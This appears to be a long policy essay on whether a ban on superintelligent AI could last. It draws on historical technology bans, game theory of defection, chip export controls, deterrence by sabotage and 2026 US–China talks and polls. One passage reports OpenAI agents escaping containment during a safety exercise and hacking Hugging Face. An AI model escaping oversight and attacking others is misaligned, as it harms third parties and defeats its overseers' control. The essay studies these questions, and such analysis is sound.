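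Nuclear weapons are the best counterexample. They are extremely powerful, yet most of the states that considered acquiring them gave up the idea. But several of those states had an ally whose nuclear weapons protected them, and nine countries have the bomb today. Having thirty countries hold back while nine go ahead is a great success for most purposes, but it would be a complete failure for a ban that one country could defeat.

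Yudkowsky and Soares argue that governments can restrict things people want, even things they badly need. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, from If Anyone Builds It, cites American rules on new medicines, housing, nuclear power and hairdressing as proof. They consider much of this regulation harmful, and think the slow approval of drugs causes far more deaths than it prevents. They also deny that superintelligence is tempting to anyone who understands it, since nobody can profit from a machine that kills everyone. In their view, the main obstacle is that people do not understand the threat.

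Most of these examples are licensing systems, which delay new medicines and houses and raise their prices but don't stop them. So they are better evidence that a government could slow AI than that it could stop it for a century. The claim about temptation is true of a ruler who shares its proponents' certainty of disaster, but one who put the chance at 5 percent might go ahead. The ban would therefore depend on every generation of leaders continuing to believe that superintelligent AI would cause a catastrophe, even though none of them had seen one.

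### Five features compared

The ratings in this table are rough judgements. They describe each technology at the time when people were deciding whether to restrict it.

| Technology | Profit | Military value | Ease of concealment | Visible harm | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firearms in Tokugawa Japan | Low | Low during a long peace | Moderate | Obvious | Swords, spears and bows |
| Biological weapons | None | Doubtful | High | Widely feared, rarely seen | Nuclear and conventional weapons |
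| Cloning and genome editing | Low so far | None | High until a child is born | Failures in animals | Fertility treatment and embryo screening |
| Recombinant DNA in 1974 | Low, but soon very high | Some | High | None | Few |
| Nuclear power in Germany | High | Low | Almost none | Chernobyl and Fukushima | Coal, gas, wind, solar and imports |
| Civil supersonic flight | Low | None | None | Audible to everyone below | Ordinary jets |
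| Superintelligence | Potentially enormous | Potentially decisive | Low for large training runs, high for research | Not yet seen | Existing and specialised AI, in part |

AI offers more potential profit than any other case in the table. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Barnett suggests that a country which developed advanced AI alone might within a decade become richer than the rest of the world combined. That is speculation, but governments would act on the gains they expected. German nuclear power is the closest comparison, but Germany could buy electricity elsewhere. Recombinant DNA shows that there may be little time to restrain a profitable field before an industry forms around it, as one already has around AI. The first major biotechnology company, Genentech, opened in 1976, and by the time insulin reached patients, an industry had grown up around the methods that Berg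 had asked scientists to postpone using.

None of the six technologies seemed likely to give a decisive military advantage while people were holding back from it. Biological weapons came closest, at least to Soviet leaders, who committed the only large violation in the sample.

The comparison with past bans is less discouraging on concealment, because a large AI project is hard to hide. A data centre with 100,000 chips needs a power station's worth of electricity. The bans on German reactors and supersonic airliners, which nobody could have broken in secret either, worked almost perfectly. If methods and hardware keep improving, though, the smallest dangerous project will become easier to hide, more like a biological weapons laboratory, which inspectors can mistake for an ordinary business. Bans on cloning and recombinant DNA held fairly well even though violations were easy to hide, because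 the experts disapproved of breaking them and had little to gain. AI researchers, by contrast, are divided about the danger, and many earn their living from work a ban would forbid.

Several of the bans followed harm that people had seen or heard. The 1974 moratorium came without such harm, but it lasted only seven months. A smaller AI disaster could rouse the public, and a government might then impose a ban. But the catastrophe the ban was meant to prevent would remain hypothetical for as long as the ban worked, and public support could fade. In Germany, twelve years after Fukushima, more people were worried about high energy prices than about reactors.

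How well substitutes work depends largely on who wants the technology. The chatbots and specialised AI that MIRI would leave legal could satisfy many patients and businesses, but not a government that feared a rival was building superintelligence, because no specialised system would protect it against that threat.

### What fifty years can show about centuries

If Enomoto is right about Japan, none of the six cases is a genuine ban dating from before 1973. Fifty years of survival is weak evidence that a ban will last for centuries. If a ban has a constant 1 percent chance of failing each year, it has about a 61 percent chance of lasting fifty years (0.99^50). If the yearly chance of failing is 0.1 percent, that figure is about 95 percent, so a ban is only about 1.6 times as likely to last fifty years at the lower rate as at the higher one. Over three centuries, however, its chance of surviving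 is about 5 percent at the higher rate and 74 percent at the lower.

A few more cases would help only a little. Suppose three independent bans had each lasted fifty years without failing. By the usual statistical standard, the risk of failure could still be as high as about 2 percent a year, and at that rate only 13 percent of bans would last a century. The actual cases are also not a random sample. People remember bans that lasted remarkably long or failed spectacularly, and nearly all of these cases come from the same half-century of world politics. Data on laws in general provide a larger sample, though few of those laws resemble a ban on a powerful technology.

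Governments sometimes give up a profitable technology, as Germany did. A new government does not automatically undo an earlier one's ban; the supersonic ban lasted through many changes of party in the White House. A ban can also remain law while one of its sponsors ignores it, as happened with the Soviet programme.

We can't tell from past bans whether a ban on AI would become more or less likely to end in any given year as it got older. Germany's ban on nuclear power became harder to reverse as owners dismantled the reactors and their staff left. The ban on supersonic flight became easier to argue against as engineers learned to control the sonic boom. A ban on AI might follow either pattern, since engineers would lose their skills but breaking the ban would also become less expensive.

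## Rival states and the incentive to defect

A government that banned superintelligence would have reason to fear that a neighbour without a ban would use the technology to dominate it. Germany did not have this worry when it closed its nuclear reactors and France kept its own. Some sceptics think fear of rival states will eventually end any ban, whatever most people want.

### The selection argument

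Suppose that all but one of the world's states forbid advanced AI. The remaining state lets its companies replace human labour with machines. Its economy grows faster than the others, so it can afford more weapons and design better ones. It might then conquer a neighbour that keeps the ban, or back a coup there. More probably, the neighbour's government would copy its policy to keep up, or lose power to a party that promised to. Similarly, Japan's lords began buying modern guns when Western warships arrived, although nobody had conquered them.

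Each time this happens, one fewer restrictive government remains. Which governments survive depends on how well they compete, and that may have little to do with how popular they are. Eventually only AI-friendly governments are left, even if most of the world would have preferred a ban.

How quickly this could happen depends on how much AI adds to growth. Matthew Barnett's scenario, in which one country's economy becomes larger than the rest of the world's combined within a decade, would require very fast growth. If the rest of the world grew by 3 percent a year, the United States, which produces about a quarter of world output, would have to grow by about 15 percent a year. A country that produced 1 percent would need about 63 percent. China grew by roughly 10 percent a year for three decades, so the American figure is at least imaginable.

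Faster-growing states do not always displace slower-growing ones. Many poor countries have survived for decades beside rich ones, and conquest has been rare since 1945. But a ban on superintelligence can fail without conquest, because a single builder is enough to break it. The selection argument matters more for who governs afterwards.

A state could also benefit from defecting without coming close to superintelligence. If it ignored the compute limits in MIRI's draft, it could sell better software and use it in its army while still being far from building anything that could destroy humanity.

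### Tax havens

Barnett compares the problem of holding every country to a ban to the problem of tax havens. Governments would collect more revenue if they all taxed capital at a high rate, but any country that sets a low rate attracts money from the others. Havens have therefore survived repeated attempts to get rid of them. A country could gain far more from AI than a tax haven earns, so Barnett expects a ban to be even harder to enforce. He concludes that a long ban would probably need a world government.

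His comparison supports only half of the selection argument. Tax havens suggest that some country will defect if it benefits from doing so, but they have not displaced the high-tax countries, most of which still tax capital. In 2021 more than 130 governments agreed on a minimum corporate tax of 15 percent, although the United States later won an exemption for its own multinationals. A country can become a tax haven by changing its laws, whereas an AI haven would need thousands of chips that only a few factories can make. While there are so few factories, other countries can refuse to supply it with chips.

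### How the incentive depends on belief

Whether a government wants to defect at all depends on how dangerous it thinks superintelligence is. Let G be the gain from building it successfully, L the loss if it causes a catastrophe, and p the probability that the government gives to the catastrophe. If restraint leaves everything as it is, building is worth (1 − p)G − pL on average. It beats restraint only if

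p < G / (G + L)

If L is nine times G, the threshold is 10 percent. A government that puts the risk at 5 percent will want to build, and one that puts it at 30 percent will not.

People differ widely in how much risk they will accept. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recount that before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept at most a three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere. By this formula, he was treating the loss as more than 300,000 times as large as the gain. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang fear that officials in an AI race might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control, in the spirit of the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red".

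When a state has a rival, its own restraint no longer guarantees that things stay as they are. In the following example, G is 10 and L is 90, in arbitrary units, and a state loses 10 if its rival succeeds first. If both build, each has an even chance of winning. The danger here comes from the technology itself, so a second project adds no risk.

| What happens | Value to a state that believes p is 5% | Value to a state that believes p is 30% |
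|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 |
| It builds alone | +5 | −20 |
| Only its rival builds | −14 | −34 |
| Both build | −4.5 | −27 |

A state that believes the risk is 5 percent does better by building, whatever its rival does. If the rival thinks the same way, both build and each gets −4.5, when both could have had 0 by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each state would cheat even if it were certain the other would comply, so trust isn't enough and someone has to make cheating unprofitable.

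A state that puts the risk at 30 percent wants to hold back as long as its rival does. If the rival builds, the state faces the danger anyway and would rather have a chance of winning. This is a problem of mutual assurance, because neither side gains by cheating but either might build if it wrongly suspects the other. In this example, the state would hold back unless it thought its rival was more than 74 percent likely to build. A state that puts the risk at 12 percent, just above the threshold, would start building if it thought that likelihood was above about 19 percent. Inspectors can therefore do a great deal of good even when everyone sincerely wants the ban.

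The result also depends on the assumption that a second project adds no risk. If each project carried a separate 30 percent risk, joining the race would be worth about −46, and the state would hold back even if its rival went ahead.

### When states disagree

Now suppose that one state puts the risk from superintelligence at 5 percent and the other at 30. The optimistic state builds whatever the other does. The cautious one would hold back if it could rely on its rival to do the same, but it can't, so it must either join the race or stop its rival. By its own estimate, stopping the project is worth at least 27, while the optimistic state expects to gain only 5 by building alone. Both could therefore benefit from a deal in which the cautious state compensates the other for holding back. But the prospect of compensation would give every government a reason to claim that it considered superintelligence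 safe.

With more states, whether anyone builds superintelligence depends on the most optimistic state able to build it. If ten states could build it and each independently had a 10 percent chance of judging the risk acceptable, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 65 percent. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect such disagreements to disappear once governments understand the threat. In *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, on the *If Anyone Builds It* website, they write that people who expect defection are imagining a 95 percent chance of great wealth and a 5 percent chance of extinction. They accept that some state might be reckless enough to take that gamble, but deny that those are the real odds. They point out that even North Korea has never used its nuclear weapons, because its leaders do not want to die.

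North Korea is an awkward example because it did build nuclear weapons, and a ban on superintelligence would have to prevent it from being built. North Korea's leaders could also see from Hiroshima what a nuclear weapon does, while there has been no comparable demonstration of superintelligence.

A government may also never face a single decision about superintelligence. It might only decide, each time, whether to train a system slightly better than the last, with a probable profit and a 1 percent chance of disaster. Over a hundred such decisions, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 63 percent. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that nobody knows which step would be fatal, which is why MIRI's draft sets its limits so low. But those limits would require a government to give up safe and profitable steps as well as the fatal one, and the claim that building is suicide does not apply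 to the safe steps.

### A coalition with inspectors

MIRI's remedy is a coalition led by the United States and China. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if the leaders of the United States, China, Russia, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom all announced that they would treat any attempt at superintelligence as a threat to their lives, even a leader who disagreed and refused to join would probably not want to test them. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the coalition might have to use military force, and that this could lead to war.

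They cite the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent. The strike shows that a government will sometimes use force to stop another from acquiring a dangerous technology, but not that force solves the problem. When Trump met Xi Jinping seventeen months later, he still raised the need to keep Iran from getting a nuclear weapon, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

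A coalition like this could work well against a weak state, but it would have a harder time if a leading member changed its mind, since nobody can safely bomb a nuclear power. The leading members will also change. China's economy was about 6 percent the size of America's in 1990 and about three-quarters by 2021, and negotiators in 1990 would hardly have thought of giving China a veto. If another country rose as fast during a ban, it would have to accept rules that two older powers had written or get its own veto, and another veto would make the limits harder to tighten.

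The naval treaty of 1922 is a discouraging precedent. Britain, the United States and Japan agreed to limit their battleships in the ratio 5:5:3. Japan came to resent its smaller share, gave notice in 1934 and left at the end of 1936. Verification was not the main difficulty, since battleships are about as easy to count as data centres.

A country in decline could be as dangerous as a rising one. Suppose that restraint would cost a state K, because it is losing a war or its place in the world, and that superintelligence would rescue it. The condition for building becomes

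p < (G + K) / (G + L)

If G is 10 and L is 90, a loss of 5 raises the threshold from 10 to 15 percent. A loss of 40, for a government facing conquest, would raise it to 50 percent. A state could therefore abandon the ban without changing its beliefs about AI, because its other prospects had become worse.

### Export controls

Controls on chips would make it harder for defectors to build superintelligent AI. Hendrycks and colleagues would require a licence for each sale of high-end AI chips and a report of every resale. More officers would visit buyers to check that the chips were still there. A chip could also use signal delays to estimate which country it was in, and disable itself if someone had smuggled it abroad. Hendrycks and colleagues intend these measures for terrorists and small hostile states. Those states have no chip industry, so controls are a fairly good answer to the tax-haven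 comparison for now.

Export controls slow a large country down but also give it a reason to become self-sufficient. By November 2026 the most advanced chip that China could buy under American licences was Nvidia's second-tier H200. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said that Chinese companies had ordered few of them because they were trying to develop their own chips (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He thought the companies were probably many years behind. Even if he is right, a ban would have to last for many years, which could give them time to catch up.

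China can also retaliate, because it supplies minerals that chip makers need. In December 2024, after the United States expanded its chip controls, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to America. It has suspended the ban until 27 January 2027, according to Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

### Deterrence by sabotage

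Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, doubt that states would honour a moratorium. Armies want abilities that it would forbid, such as hacking, and without verification each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. They are criticising a voluntary halt, so their objection applies less to MIRI's draft, which includes inspectors and penalties.

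"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes relying on a threat instead, which it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If a state saw a rival trying to dominate the world through AI, it would sabotage the project. It would have reason to do so whether it expected the rival to control the system or lose control of it. Spies would begin by reading the developers' messages. Hackers or disloyal employees might then tamper with the training data or the weights so that the finished system performed poorly. If that failed, the state could openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply, then fire missiles at the building, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI.

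Hendrycks and colleagues think the superpowers are already in this position, because large data centres are hard to protect. Building one underground could take three to five times as long, and hackers could still get in. To keep the standoff stable, Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to make clear in advance how they would escalate, to place data centres far from cities and not to fortify them. They also want inspections, so that nobody attacks a data centre that only runs ordinary chatbots.

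Critics doubt that threatening to sabotage rival AI projects is enough like nuclear deterrence to work. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but nobody can say exactly when an AI project becomes a bid for dominance. A government could therefore attack a harmless project or wait until it is too late to stop a dangerous one. Secrecy also weakens deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs are unpredictable enough to hide many cyberattacks. But developers who mistake an attack for a bug will fix it and try again, so hidden sabotage delays a project without deterring anyone.

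Open attacks would be clearer but could start a war. As an example of how far a fearful state might go, Hendrycks and colleagues cite the United States, which seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The Americans held back, though they were far stronger, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

Deterrence by sabotage would be a poor basis for a ban lasting decades, and Hendrycks and colleagues say the standoff is not meant to last that long. Such deterrence works only while each side can damage the other's projects. Their model is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable. The United States withdrew in 2002, about ten years after the Soviet Union collapsed. AI might upset the balance sooner, because a country that pulled ahead would probably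 get better at cyber defence too. And if better methods let developers use smaller data centres, saboteurs would have more trouble finding them.

### The case for a world government

If bans end because states compete, a world government would remove the cause. It would have no rivals to overtake it, and it could arrest violators without starting a war between states and inspect sites without the consent of several governments. Barnett does not recommend a world government, and notes that its founders might have to go to war with countries that refused to join. He says people can treat this either as a reason to think a long ban infeasible or as one of the harms of attempting it, and that either way it counts against campaigning for such a ban.

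One government would not necessarily keep a ban longer than several would. Suppose that five states could each end the ban, and that each has a 1 percent chance per year of becoming AI-friendly. The ban then has about a 5 percent chance of ending each year, compared with 1 percent under a world government that is equally likely to become AI-friendly. But if any four of the states could contain the fifth, the ban would fail only if two or more became AI-friendly at about the same time. The chance of that is about 0.1 percent per year, well below the world government's 1 percent.

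So separate states could protect a ban more reliably than a single world government, if they could contain a defector and did not all change their minds at once. A discovery that seemed to make superintelligence safe might well persuade several governments to abandon the ban in the same year.

One possible compromise is an international body with power over AI alone. The United States proposed a similar body for nuclear technology in 1946, in the Baruch Plan. It would have controlled all dangerous nuclear work, and no country could have used a veto to escape punishment. The Americans offered to give up their bombs once the controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted them to destroy the bombs first, and the plan was never adopted. A country that led in AI could easily have the same argument with one that was behind.

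### The United States and China in late 2026

By late November 2026 the US and Chinese governments had agreed to discuss the risks of AI, but neither had proposed to stop developing it. They held their first AI dialogue in September as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Before his summit with Xi in Washington that month, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026).

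After the summit, the United States and China announced a continuing dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a report by ChinaTechNews.com, quotes the White House calling the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council calling them the "AI Dialogue". Trump's administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the American name does not mean the talks are about superintelligence in the usual sense. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the two countries would share testing methods but keep competing, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

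On 16 November the United States announced new restrictions to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in overseas data centres, and Beijing threatened countermeasures. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days later, their third meeting that year. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. But Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks mentions this, and Udinmwen's (2026) *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the agreement would work. Trump said that both leaders favoured at least minimal safeguards. Asked what those would be, he replied that they had not discussed definitions, according to the Czech report *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým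 čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil* (iDNES.cz).

American officials still describe AI as a race. "Whoever wins SI wins," Trump told reporters, and Bessent said that the United States "must stay ahead", according to *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026), an article for The Epoch Times. Both men are talking about the gain from winning and the loss from coming second, and they say little about p. Trump has also said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, which seems to rule out a treaty like MIRI's while he is president.

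Others in Washington and the industry are more worried. On 22 November Alexandr Wang wrote in an essay that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared the essay and called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, Voice of America reports.

The two governments scheduled the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, and the leaders expected to meet again in Miami in December, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. An incident channel could help with mutual assurance, because a quick explanation of an accident might prevent a false alarm, but it would not stop a government that wanted to build superintelligent AI.

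For now, much of this cooperation depends on Xi and Trump, whose term ends in January 2029. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", The Straits Times reports. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told the newspaper that frequent summits are ultimately valuable if they build institutions that can settle disputes without the presidents.

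## Changes inside a country that could end a ban

A ban could end even if no foreign rival threatened the country, because its leaders, voters and circumstances change. Trump and Xi, for example, will both leave office, and any ban would last only if their successors kept it. Several of these changes would favour an AI-friendly government, though each also meets some resistance.

### Leaders and voters who did not choose the ban

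If the United States banned superintelligence in 2030, it would hold 25 presidential elections over the following century. Nobody can win more than two, so at least 13 people would serve as president. By the end of that century, everyone who had argued over the original law would be dead. Their successors would know the arguments only from books, and an ambitious politician might promise to repeal the old restriction.

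But politicians leave most inherited laws alone, as Friedrich Merz did when he became German chancellor and kept the reactors closed. People also come to see old rules as right. A commenter on *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, a forum post about how governments would react to an AI disaster, predicted that once a subject has laws, people stop reasoning about it morally and assume that whatever is legal is good. The commenter worried that AI researchers would treat safety as paperwork. The same habit could help a ban last, since people might think it wrong to build superintelligence simply because it was illegal.

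However, habit is better at preserving a law than at updating one. A government that took the ban for granted might not keep lowering the limits as training methods improved, or even notice that enforcement had lapsed. In 2026 Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, said that the state would stop issuing permits for data centres. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that an advocacy group found the state still issuing some, and that officials then shut down an automatic permit system.

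US Senate rules would help protect a ban from repeal by later governments. Most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, and since 1979 neither party has held 60 seats for more than a few months. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* points out that a determined opponent can stop a federal law much more easily than supporters can pass one. This is an obstacle to passing a ban now, but it would also hinder anyone who later tried to repeal one. However, a simple majority of senators could abolish the 60-vote rule or cut the enforcers' budget, and a president could appoint enforcers who did not believe in the ban. In Britain, a government with a majority in the House of Commons can repeal almost any law, though the House of Lords can delay it for about a year.

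The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) describes a survey by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC in which people under 30 expressed more concern about AI than people of 60 or older. If they keep that view as they age, the electorate could become more supportive of restrictions on AI for a few decades. Their grandchildren might be less concerned, especially if they had known only the safe and useful AI that remained on sale under a ban.

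### How success hides the danger

While a ban works, nobody sees the catastrophe it is meant to prevent, and people often take a long absence of harm as a sign of safety. Where vaccines had made measles rare, for example, some parents came to fear the vaccine more than the disease. But a century without a disaster under an effective ban would not show whether superintelligence is deadly or harmless, because nobody would have built it.

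Violations that harmed nobody would be real evidence that systems just above the legal limit are safe. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a citizen thinks there is a 50 percent chance that such systems are dangerous, and that if they are, each has a 30 percent chance of causing a visible disaster. If inspectors then uncover five illegal systems that hurt nobody, she should lower her estimate from 50 percent to about 14 percent. Supporters of the ban could answer that none of the five had reached the level where the danger starts. They might be right, but voters would have to accept this without proof, because only a catastrophe could confirm it.

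A taboo can last without fresh evidence. No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, although few of today's leaders were alive then. Many people still find human cloning repugnant, although as far as anyone knows it has never hurt a person. But both taboos concern things people can picture. Governments kept testing nuclear weapons for decades, for example, so most people have seen films of the explosions. A forbidden AI training run looks the same as a permitted one. The public might well develop a horror of machines smarter than people, but officials would still have to explain why an ordinary-looking experiment in a university computer room was a step towards building one.

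### Forgone wealth and medicine

If superintelligence could safely have added one percentage point a year to economic growth, then after fifty years of a ban people would be almost 40 percent poorer than they might have been. They would not feel this as a loss, because nobody would have lived in the richer world, although they could see what they were missing if a foreign country had no ban. Someone dying of a disease that AI might have cured is more likely to object. In 1988 AIDS activists besieged the US Food and Drug Administration to demand experimental treatments, and over the next few years the agency created faster routes to approval.

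Patients could weaken the ban without repealing it by pressing officials for more of the medical exceptions that MIRI's draft allows. Each new exception would have sympathetic supporters, and after enough exceptions, the ban might not restrict much.

However, a ban would reduce the money available to fight it. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $116 million in the 2026 election cycle, mainly to Republicans. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $50 million, also mostly to Republicans. Investors would have less reason to spend such sums on an industry with no legal future. But most proposals would leave chatbots, chips and many data centres legal. The companies that sell them would still be rich and gain from looser limits, so this lobby would probably shrink less than the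 German nuclear industry's did.

Some people would gain from keeping the ban. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, told the Associated Press that he could imagine self-driving trucks running up and down the motorway all day and night. Workers whose jobs depended on the ban could defend it through their unions and votes. Some companies might join them. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) observes that when towns restrict new data centres, existing owners face less competition and may be able to charge higher rents. A firm that sold the best chatbot the law allowed would be in a similar position.

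MIRI's draft would not save Theusch's job, however, because it allows self-driving vehicles. A ban protects workers only if it covers the AI that would replace them, and most of that AI is far less capable than superintelligence. Legislators could gain the workers' support by broadening the ban, but everyone else would then lose more from it.

### Emergencies and accidents

A government in a war, a pandemic or a debt crisis might hope that AI could solve the crisis, and make an exception to the ban. Emergencies let leaders do in weeks what would otherwise take years of argument. Emergency exceptions can be brief. Germany delayed closing its last reactors by only three and a half months during its energy crisis. An exception for superintelligence could be much harder to end, because the people who granted it might not be able to switch the system off.

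An AI accident could have the opposite effect. *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* argues that governments would not ignore an AI disaster, even if they ignored the lessons of Covid, because the public treats a pandemic as a natural event but blames a nuclear meltdown on an industry. No deaths have been conclusively linked to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, yet activists then won rules so strict that new American reactors became uneconomic. The post concludes that AI research would nearly stop if the media could blame one AI company for millions of deaths.

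Three Mile Island is weaker evidence than it seems, because American utilities had already cut reactor orders as costs rose and demand slowed. Commenters on the post raised other problems. Experts might argue for a year over whether an AI had caused the disaster. Small accidents are more likely than large ones and might change little. Nuclear regulation fell mainly on civilian power and left the weapons programme alone, so after an AI disaster the public might lose access to powerful chips while military laboratories carried on. A government attacked by AI might even want more capable AI to defend itself.

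The United States had a small accident in July 2026, when more than a thousand of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that act on their own) escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Bernie Sanders cited the attack when he announced his bill, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. Congress has not passed the bill. An accident might do more to revive an existing ban than to create a new one, because the government would already have inspectors and penalties and would only have to use them. But a ban that worked well would make accidents rarer.

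### Three recent reversals

Governments and companies have already abandoned or postponed several restraints on AI, though none of these was a ban on developing it.

In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required developers to tell the government about any training run above 10^26 FLOP and share their safety test results. Donald Trump had promised to cancel the order, and he did so on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. It had lasted less than fifteen months, so hardly anyone had come to think of it as normal. The reversal shows that a new leader can undo a predecessor's policy, but it is weak evidence of how easily one could undo a statute, because repealing a law takes a vote of Congress and not just a president's signature. The order also left companies free to build whatever they liked, which a ban would not.

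Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped the pledge and said it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Its leaders were still worried about the danger, and that September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down, as The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) recounts. A company can therefore abandon restraint even when its leaders still believe in it. A statute would solve part of this problem, because a company cannot repeal a law when it becomes inconvenient, and the law would also bind Anthropic's American competitors, though not those abroad.

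The European case does involve a statute. The EU's AI Act of 2024 set out duties for the makers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026. In July 2026 an amending law postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices. Companies had complained about the cost, and the technical standards they needed in order to comply were not ready. The EU weakened the Act within about two years, without any upheaval in European politics.

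But the EU kept all of the Act's outright prohibitions, such as the one on social scoring, and added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material. Outright bans may have been easier to keep because few respectable companies make money from what they forbid. That would not be true of a ban on superintelligence. All three reversals came within three years, too soon to show what happens when a new generation inherits a restriction.

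### What Americans told pollsters

The United States has no ban yet, but the forces that would support or undermine one are already active. In September and October 2026, pollsters repeatedly asked about restricting AI, and the answers depended heavily on the choices offered. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports a survey of more than 1,300 likely voters by Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a survey of 1,000 registered voters by the communications firm Bryson Gillette. The Blaze describes a poll of 2,064 adults conducted for Politico. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports another national survey.

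| Poll | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Data for Progress | Support or oppose a proposal to pause advanced AI temporarily and prohibit superintelligent programs permanently | 68% support, 25% oppose |
| Bryson Gillette | Support or oppose companies building superintelligent AI, defined as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion | 58% oppose |
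| Quinnipiac | Which of four options comes closest to what US companies should do | 30% stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |
| Politico | Pause AI development to reduce the risks, or continue | 48% pause, 31% continue, 22% don't know |
| AP-NORC | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right speed | 64% too fast, 8% too slowly, 27% about right |

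A ban looks most popular when the alternative is to do nothing. Data for Progress combined a pause and a ban in one proposal, so someone who wanted only the pause might well have said yes. When Quinnipiac offered the option of slowing down, more people chose it than chose to stop. Even the 30 percent who chose to stop were choosing a temporary pause, since the halt would end once somebody could evaluate the systems. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, based on a September poll, also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

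Bryson Gillette's question comes closest to measuring support for a ban on superintelligence itself, and its definition of superintelligence is close to the usual one. But a person can oppose what a company is doing without wanting to imprison its engineers. None of these questions measured whether people would keep a ban for decades, or accept inspections and more expensive computers to enforce it.

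Agreement between the parties may be the most encouraging result for a ban's durability. According to Data for Progress, 72 percent of Democrats and 63 percent of Republicans supported the proposal. A ban with that much support on both sides would be less likely to end when one party replaced the other. The gap was wider in the AP-NORC survey, where about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. Republicans were also more likely to prioritize economic growth and competition with China, which are the usual arguments for lifting a ban.

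### Data centres on the ballot

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*, voters rejected a rule that would have required public hearings before the city approved large industrial projects. Of the 47 measures decided in 2026 by 4 November, 46 went against the industry, according to a count by the election website Ballotpedia cited in Chen's *Election results 2026* (2026). Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) adds that citizens, not officials, had proposed more than half of the November measures. It also cites an estimate that the industry outspent local campaigners by about 100 to 1, but the estimate comes from a group that opposes data centres.

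Most of the measures on data centres stopped short of a ban, despite headlines about states banning them. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) reports that at least six places voted specifically to ban construction and halt planned projects. The Ohio cities of Urbana and Hubbard passed bans with 76 and 77 percent of the vote. A measure in Maine suspends building for only 180 days. The most common approach, especially in the Midwest, was to limit how much electricity a data centre may use, typically to 25 megawatts.

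A 25-megawatt limit would do little to prevent superintelligence. If each H100 chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, 25 megawatts can run more than 16,000 of them. Working together efficiently, they could reach 10^24 FLOP, the upper limit in MIRI's draft, in less than a day.

One Kansas measure is a more interesting model for a lasting ban. For ten years it forbids data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it, so new officials cannot quietly drop the rule. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence could not copy this nationally, because the United States has no national referendums, but some states could hold statewide votes.

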